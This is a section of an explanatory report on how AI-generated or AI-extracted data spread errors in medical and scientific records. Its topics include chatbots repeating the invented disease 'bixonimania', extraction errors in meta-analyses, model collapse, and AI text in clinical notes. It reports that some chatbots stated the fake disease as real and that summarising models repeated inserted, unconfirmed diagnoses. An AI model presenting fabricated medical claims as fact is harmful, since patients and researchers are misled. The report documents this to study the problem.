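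The second preprint was *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), whose authors don't exist. Its abstract looks like an ordinary clinical trial report, with 50 participants and a control group, but anyone who read further would have seen that the paper was fake. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the entire paper was made up.

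By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was telling users that blue light caused it. Osmanovic Thunström attributes these answers to the web pages companies use to train their models. Training is an unlikely source for the earliest answers, because the team had begun posting only a few weeks or months before. The chatbots more likely found the pages through a web search.

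The claim entered a peer-reviewed journal in November 2024. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis*, studied 250 patients in India with dark circles under their eyes. When discussing screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the fake preprints. None of their measurements depended on the claim, but it appeared to support their finding that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time on screens.

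It isn't known whether a chatbot suggested the reference, but the authors, reviewers and editors all seem to have accepted it without reading the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the journal article then made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, though she didn't describe a controlled test.

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and notes that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it. Both corrections came only around the time of the *Nature* report, which suggests that routine checks would not have caught the error. An ordinary extraction error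 would be harder to find because it would lack clues such as Izgubljenovic's full name, which roughly means "lying loser".

### Errors in evidence synthesis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers first copy numbers from each paper into a table, and increasingly try to use LLMs for this step. The table may have only 20 rows, so a single mistake can have a large effect on the estimate.

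The usual method gives each study a weight of one divided by its squared standard error. Suppose five equally large trials each have 100 patients per group, and the results within each group have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of a group's average is then 1. If an LLM enters that 1 as the standard deviation for one of the trials, the trial will look ten times as precise as it is and get 100 times the weight. It will make up 96% of the combined estimate instead of 20%. (A random-effects analysis, which allows for real differences between trials, would usually limit the damage.)

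Classification mistakes, including those that people make, can also bias reviews that reuse earlier studies. In August 2026 a dermatology journal retracted a review of treatments for dark marks that remain after skin inflammation. According to *RETRACTION* (2026), the authors had counted a study of pigmentation caused by ultraviolet light as a study of these marks, which biased both the combined effect and the rating of the strength of the evidence. The authors asked for the retraction three months after publication, and the notice doesn't mention AI.

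Early tests of LLMs on this work are encouraging but small. The review by Ge and colleagues describes a test by Goldenholz and others in which LLMs read notes from a simulated trial of an epilepsy drug. The resulting estimate of the drug's effect was within 1% of the estimate from human reading, and symptom rates were within 3%. In another test, by Golnari and others, Gemini 1.0 Pro used a detailed guide to the subject built by experts, and matched an expert summary of the evidence on 17 drugs for a rare form of epilepsy. The first test used invented notes, which are probably tidier than real ones, and neither test shows how often an LLM would distort a typical meta-analysis.

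A statistical correction helps little with so few rows. But researchers can check every number against the paper, and this would be quicker if the LLM gave the page and sentence for each one. The completed table should keep those references, because later reviewers may copy numbers from it without checking the original studies.

### What a later user needs

The most useful thing a dataset's creators can release is the validation sample itself, with both labels for each record, an identifier that links it to the main table, and its probability of selection. A later researcher could apply PPI or DSL to a question the creators never considered, or link the checked records to a new outcome and see whether the model's errors depend on it.

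Privacy rules often prevent this for medical records. The next best option is a set of counts. For one yes-or-no variable, four counts cover every combination of the model's answer and the expert's. If the company reports these separately for each of two drugs, and for patients with and without the outcome, it releases only 16 numbers. Those are enough to detect most of the differential error that would bias a comparison of the drugs. Small counts can still identify patients, so rare outcomes may need broader groups.

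Sondhi's list for survival models is also short, with 49 numbers for four covariates. It contains $\mathbf{B}$, two matrices of the same size for calculating the confidence interval, and one number for judging whether the approximation is good enough.

Information about each record helps in other ways:

- **The source passage** lets a user who has access to the documents check a label, or draw a new validation sample for a different question.
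- **The model version, prompt and date** show whether a company changed models partway through. They also let a user find and relabel every record from a version that turns out to be faulty.
- **The origin of a copied value** lets a database find the other copies when someone corrects one of them.

Curators who correct a model's label should keep the original beside the new one. Overwriting it fixes the record but erases the evidence of how the model errs. The checked records then look perfect, and a later researcher may wrongly assume that the unchecked ones are just as good.

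Protein databases already use a form of record-level provenance. Curators attach an *evidence code* to each label to show where it came from, such as an experiment or a computer prediction. Schnoes and colleagues recommend these codes because software can read them, so users can keep only the functions tested in a laboratory. The codes are a standard part of the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, and Swiss-Prot also uses them.

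The standards that Sondhi reviews include no equivalent for medical data. Two checklists for health research, PALISADE (2022) and SUITABILITY (2024), cover transparency and whether data suit their purpose, but neither is specific to extracted variables. Flatiron's VALID framework is more thorough, but the company runs the checks, and they don't give later users the figures needed to correct their own analyses. Sondhi's list is a proposal that companies can ignore. Ge and colleagues' call for researchers to report model versions, prompts and how clinicians checked the output is also voluntary. For now, a researcher who buys or downloads extracted data will often have to ask for the validation results by group and outcome, preferably before choosing the dataset.

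## Whether AI-generated data distort what later models learn

Errors can also spread when developers train new models on existing data. A model trained on mislabelled proteins, for instance, will tend to give the same wrong labels to newly discovered ones. Hospital records and scientific papers, which are also common training material, now contain a lot of text that AI helped to write.

AI-generated data can harm later models in two ways. Generated text may include too few rare cases, because models tend to produce common ones. Models trained on extracted variables may also learn the labelling errors in them. Most research has been on repeated training on generated text, which can make models' output less varied and less accurate, an effect called *model collapse*.

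### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-ray reports, and one of them describes a rare tumour. A model learns exactly how often each finding occurs and writes 1,000 new reports. On average, one of these will describe the tumour, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none do and the next model learns only from the new reports, it can't reproduce the finding unless it has learned it from another source. After four rounds of this, there is about a 69% chance that no report will mention the tumour. For a finding that starts in 10 of the 1,000 reports, the chance is about 2%.

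The settings that developers use to generate text can speed up the loss of less likely words. Under a common setting called nucleus sampling, a model picks each word at random from only the most likely ones, such as those that make up 95% of the probability. With a 95% cutoff, a model that gives "normal" a 99% chance and "mass" a 1% chance will never write "mass" at that point, however many reports it generates.

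Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse, and *Nature* published their results in 2024. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), they trained each generation of models entirely on the previous generation's output, and rare patterns disappeared. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) reports that they also found collapse when they kept a small fraction of the original data.

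Later researchers have used "model collapse" to mean different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions that include any loss of accuracy compared with training on real data alone, the disappearance of rare cases, and the appearance of invented ones. Under the first definition, a model that gets slightly less accurate has collapsed, although most people would still find it useful. These differing definitions account for some of the disagreement over whether collapse is avoidable.

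### How later models inherit wrong labels

Researchers sometimes use an LLM's labels to train a smaller and cheaper model, as Pangakis and Wolken did with GPT-4's labels. The smaller model's labels could then train another one. Suppose each model reproduces the labels it learned from with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. If a share $p$ of the old labels are positive, the share of new labels that are positive is

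$$p' = 0.90p + 0.01(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.89p.$$

The table shows what happens to a rare condition and a common one if this continues.

| True prevalence | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 27.7% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 9.1% |

Recorded prevalence drifts towards 9.1% whatever the true prevalence, because at that rate each round adds as many false positives as it loses true positives. The rare condition therefore becomes more common in the data, whereas in model collapse it would tend to disappear. The labels also become less informative. After ten rounds, a 10-point difference between two groups would shrink to about 3 points.

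Including true labels in each round limits the drift. If half of the labels are true, the 1% condition settles at 1.8%, almost twice its true rate, and the 30% condition settles at 27.9%. If only a tenth are true, they settle at 5.0% and 19.6%.

Real retraining does not necessarily repeat errors in this way, because a model learns patterns that connect notes to labels and doesn't have to copy each label. If an older model missed 10% of rashes at random, most notes that describe a rash would still have the right label, and the new model might learn to label all of them correctly. But if the older model always missed rashes that doctors call "skin changes", the new one would probably miss them too. It could repeat that error without adding to it, and the recorded prevalence would then stay wrong by the same amount rather than growing or shrinking with each retraining. A later model could also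 reproduce differences in error rates between hospitals or groups of patients.

### Medical models trained on their own output

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested repeated training on several kinds of medical data. They first trained a model on real records and used it to generate synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original base model on only the synthetic records, and repeated the process until they had four generations after the first. Because they restarted from the base model each time, any decline came from the data and not from the extra training.

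Much of the work used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On 216,307 chest X-ray reports, its vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. Pneumonia and other common conditions remained, but masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. The results were also poor on 790 clinical notes from several specialties.

| | Real notes | First synthetic generation | Second | Fourth |
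|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different medical terms | 656 | 464 | 379 | 222 |
| Perplexity on real notes | 17 | 81 | 214 | 787 |

*Perplexity* is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so a higher perplexity on real notes means the model predicts them less well. At the same time, the models became very confident about text like their own, so a developer who tested them only on synthetic notes would have thought they were improving.

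A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently. When the team trained it on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. Many of the new words were irrelevant, while terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Counting distinct words alone would have made the records seem richer.

The experiment closest to training on inherited labels used a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. The experiment kept the same 9,781 real images and replaced only the training reports with AI-generated ones. By the fourth generation, 0.9% of the reports were unique, compared with 96.2% at the start. Average sensitivity for five dangerous findings fell from 80% to 8%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the image showed a serious problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Real images did not prevent the decline because the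 model was learning to match them to increasingly generic reports.

The model generated reports with beam search, which may have made this worse because it looks for the most probable text instead of sampling at random. When the model's predictions for an image are uncertain, the most probable report is likely to be a standard report of normal findings, and the next generation of the model is then trained on it.

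Some of the figures also conflict. In one analysis, sensitivity for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of images with a reported pneumothorax rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, although 95.2% of the reports also counted as normal. The keyword rule that He and colleagues describe may explain this. It checks for a negation only in the 30 characters before a finding. In a standard sentence such as "There is no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the "no" comes about 40 characters before "pneumothorax", so the rule would miss it and record a collapsed lung. If this is what happened, the rise is an extraction error. An error in the keyword rule would affect the detection rates but not the finding that the reports became less varied.

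Two doctors also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which model generation had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% from the next generation, and about 88% from the last two. These results confirm the decline, but they also show that the first model was already weak.

In a separate test with an image generator, the share of synthetic X-rays that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%. Women were not rare in the original data, so repeated training can also distort common characteristics.

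These conditions were harsh because, after the first round, the training data contained no real reports or notes, and nobody corrected the model's output before the next model learned from it. Hospitals keep their doctors' old notes when they start using AI, and He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice. None of the models they tested is close to the best current ones, though the results for Qwen3-8B suggest that a larger model isn't automatically safe.

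### Keeping real data

The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues came from Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They found that models did not collapse if developers kept the real data and added each round's synthetic data to it, instead of replacing the old data. Kazdan and colleagues later found the same contrast across several tasks, according to *Who’s afraid of synthetic data?*

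Estimating an average shows why accumulation helps. Suppose a team measures the blood pressure of 1,000 patients, then generates 1,000 synthetic patients with that average and a realistic spread. If each new average uses only the latest batch, the random errors add up, and after 100 rounds the variance of the estimate is 101 times what it was at the start. If the team keeps all the earlier batches, each new one has less influence than the last. The variance is then multiplied by

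$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

The standard error never grows by more than about 28%, even when real patients make up only 1% of the data.

Accumulating data is less effective against errors that push in the same direction every round, because it slows the drift without stopping it. In the relabelling example, suppose each round adds a new batch of labelled records and keeps all the old ones. The 1% condition would appear at 2.6% after ten rounds, compared with 6.6% if each batch replaced the last. But it would reach 4.0% after 100 rounds and keep rising slowly towards 9.1%.

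*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds a similar limit when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic. More data removes most of the error, but some remains if the synthetic data follow a different relationship from the real data. In its formula, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so 10% synthetic data leaves about 1% of the error that training on synthetic data alone would leave, and 50% leaves about 25%. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues also found that collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a permanent error can be small.

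Other theoretical work also indicates that some real data makes a large difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement in a simplified statistical setting, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulation can't make a model better from one round to the next. Fresh real data could improve the model, and would also cover diseases and treatments that appeared after the original data were collected.

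The practical evidence favours small shares of synthetic data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* tested mixtures with up to 50% synthetic data and found that models maintained their performance over one to three training rounds when the share was 10% to 20%. This finding doesn't establish a safe limit for other data, since quality checks and the type of data also affect the result.

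He and colleagues tested three remedies using GPT-2 and radiology reports. One was to mix in a new sample of real reports in each round. The table shows how well the fourth-generation model predicted real reports.

| Real share of the training data | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The original model's perplexity was about 5.4. He and colleagues conclude that substantial protection may require at least 50% to 75% real data, but 25% prevented almost all of the increase in perplexity. The generated reports were still extremely repetitive, with only 43 different words at 25% real data, compared with 62 with none. A model can apparently still predict real reports while writing very monotonous ones, perhaps because nucleus sampling removes the less likely words. This matters most to developers who plan to train models on the generated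 reports.

Another remedy was to generate 25,000 synthetic reports per round instead of 5,000, but this didn't help. Perplexity was 347, compared with 212 for the smaller set, and He and colleagues conclude that the extra data made the decline worse. That is hard to establish from these figures because the standard deviation for the smaller set was 209. But there is no sign that more synthetic data can replace real data.

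The third remedy was filtering. The team kept the synthetic reports most like real ones and, to preserve unusual cases, favoured real reports that were unlike the rest. With 25% real data, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 but barely changed perplexity. It worked better for images, where 25% real data with filtering gave roughly the same quality as 50% without it. Favouring unusual reports also makes rare conditions look more common, so prevalence estimates from the filtered data need to be adjusted for the selection. *From Collapse to Improvement* notes that nobody has yet evaluated filtering methods thoroughly.

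Synthetic data can help with rare cases if each synthetic record is based on a real one. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes. Systems trained on the rewritten notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as those trained on the originals, but they were worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes because the rewriting had dropped some details. For notes of more than 2,000 words, one Llama model kept only 31% of the facts. Rewriting the notes in short chunks raised this to 79% but added slightly more false claims. Even so, adding rewritten notes to the training data improved predictions of rare codes.

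### How much AI text is in records and papers

Many doctors now use ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that 20.1% of visit notes involved a scribe by the end of March 2025, less than three months after the technology launched there. By 2026, 70% of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco health system were using one, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much of the record AI wrote.

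*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* counted the words in 248 notes. The AI scribe drafted 44,589 words, and clinicians deleted 2,274 of them and added 18,140 of their own. AI text made up roughly 70% to 78% of the final notes, depending on which reported total is used for their length. At least half of the notes had no deletions, but word counts can't show whether the drafts were accurate or the clinicians missed mistakes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger check, in which Asgari and colleagues found invented content in 1.47% of sentences in AI-generated notes and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. Omissions are probably harder for a busy doctor to notice than invented content.

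Hospital records contained a lot of repetition before AI. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) examined 435,797 notes written between 1998 and 2025 and found copied or templated text in 61% of them. Keeping human-written notes therefore doesn't guarantee independent observations, since one doctor's mistake may appear in many later notes.

AI text in a record can also mislead a model that reads the record without training on it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis into the records of hospital patients and asked recent models to summarise each stay. The main model, a version of Gemma 4, repeated 24.6% of the inserted diagnoses that often occur with the patient's condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do. It almost always described them as possible rather than confirmed. Standard measures of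 summary quality didn't detect the problem. A doctor who reviewed 24 of the cases thought that only 14 of the insertions were unsupported, but 7 of those 14 reached the summary. Another model extracting diagnoses from the summaries might record some of the unconfirmed diagnoses as present.

Estimates for scientific papers rely mostly on changes in vocabulary. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for words that became more common after ChatGPT's release. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while the earlier trend would have predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have helped with at least

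$$\frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 25\%$$

of them. Combining many such words gave an estimate of 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports a similar 87% for astronomy in the first half of 2026.

Other methods give much lower figures. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial detector flagged 11.3% of articles published in *JAMA Network Open* in March 2025. The detector is designed to flag articles in which AI generated more than a tenth of the text, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues count any sign of assistance, and their figure is for a date nine months later. Wolfrath and colleagues found that only 3.1% of the flagged articles disclosed AI help with the writing, so disclosures are a poor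 guide to its use.

Most of this text is probably not the kind of synthetic data that matters for model collapse. Astronomers who declare their use of AI nearly always say they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing, and a paper edited this way can still report real measurements. Holzwarth and colleagues also found signs of AI in 68% of short passages from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. None of these estimates measures how often a model supplied a claim or a number, as may have happened with the invented disease bixonimania.

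A made-up measurement is riskier than a made-up idea, a distinction the biologist Thomas Burger makes in Öz's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (2026). Researchers still have to test a drug that a model proposes, but if a model fills in a missing measurement, its estimate becomes part of the evidence. *Scientific slop* warns that later software would treat such errors as fact if they entered ClinVar, a database that links genetic variants to disease, but it doesn't measure how many entries are affected.

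### Testing the effect in a real archive

The experiments show what happens when models learn mostly from other models' output, and the surveys show that AI-assisted text is common in real archives. To connect these findings, researchers would have to measure how much the AI text in an actual archive changes a model trained on it.

A hospital could test this by keeping two notes for each visit, one written by the doctor and one drafted by an AI scribe and edited by the doctor as usual. Researchers would train one model on the doctors' notes and others on sets in which, say, 20% or 70% of the notes came from the scribe. Experts would label a separate set of visits for testing, using recordings and test results so that the labels didn't depend on either kind of note. Since all the models would be trained on the same visits, lower sensitivity for a rare condition in the models trained on scribe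 notes would suggest that those notes were the cause. To test whether the effect compounds, researchers could use the trained models to help draft the notes for another round.

The test set would need to be large for rare conditions. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 takes about 680 true cases for each model, by the formula in "When errors differ between groups", or fewer if both models read the same cases. A random sample would need around 68,000 visits to include that many cases of a condition with 1% prevalence. Selecting more visits where the condition is likely would reduce the number of visits needed.

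Hospitals could also monitor their existing records if they stored the source of each passage, as He and colleagues recommend. Some scribe companies already calculate how much of a draft remains after editing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes one such measure, which equals 1 minus the ratio of edited words to the length of the final note. Hospitals would need to combine it with expert checks of the facts, because deleting the word "no" counts as a single edit but can reverse a diagnosis.

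For extracted variables, developers would need to record which training labels came from a model and which from an expert. They should also report the dates of the records they used, because even if a hospital keeps decades of human-written notes, those notes won't help a model trained only on records from the last two years.
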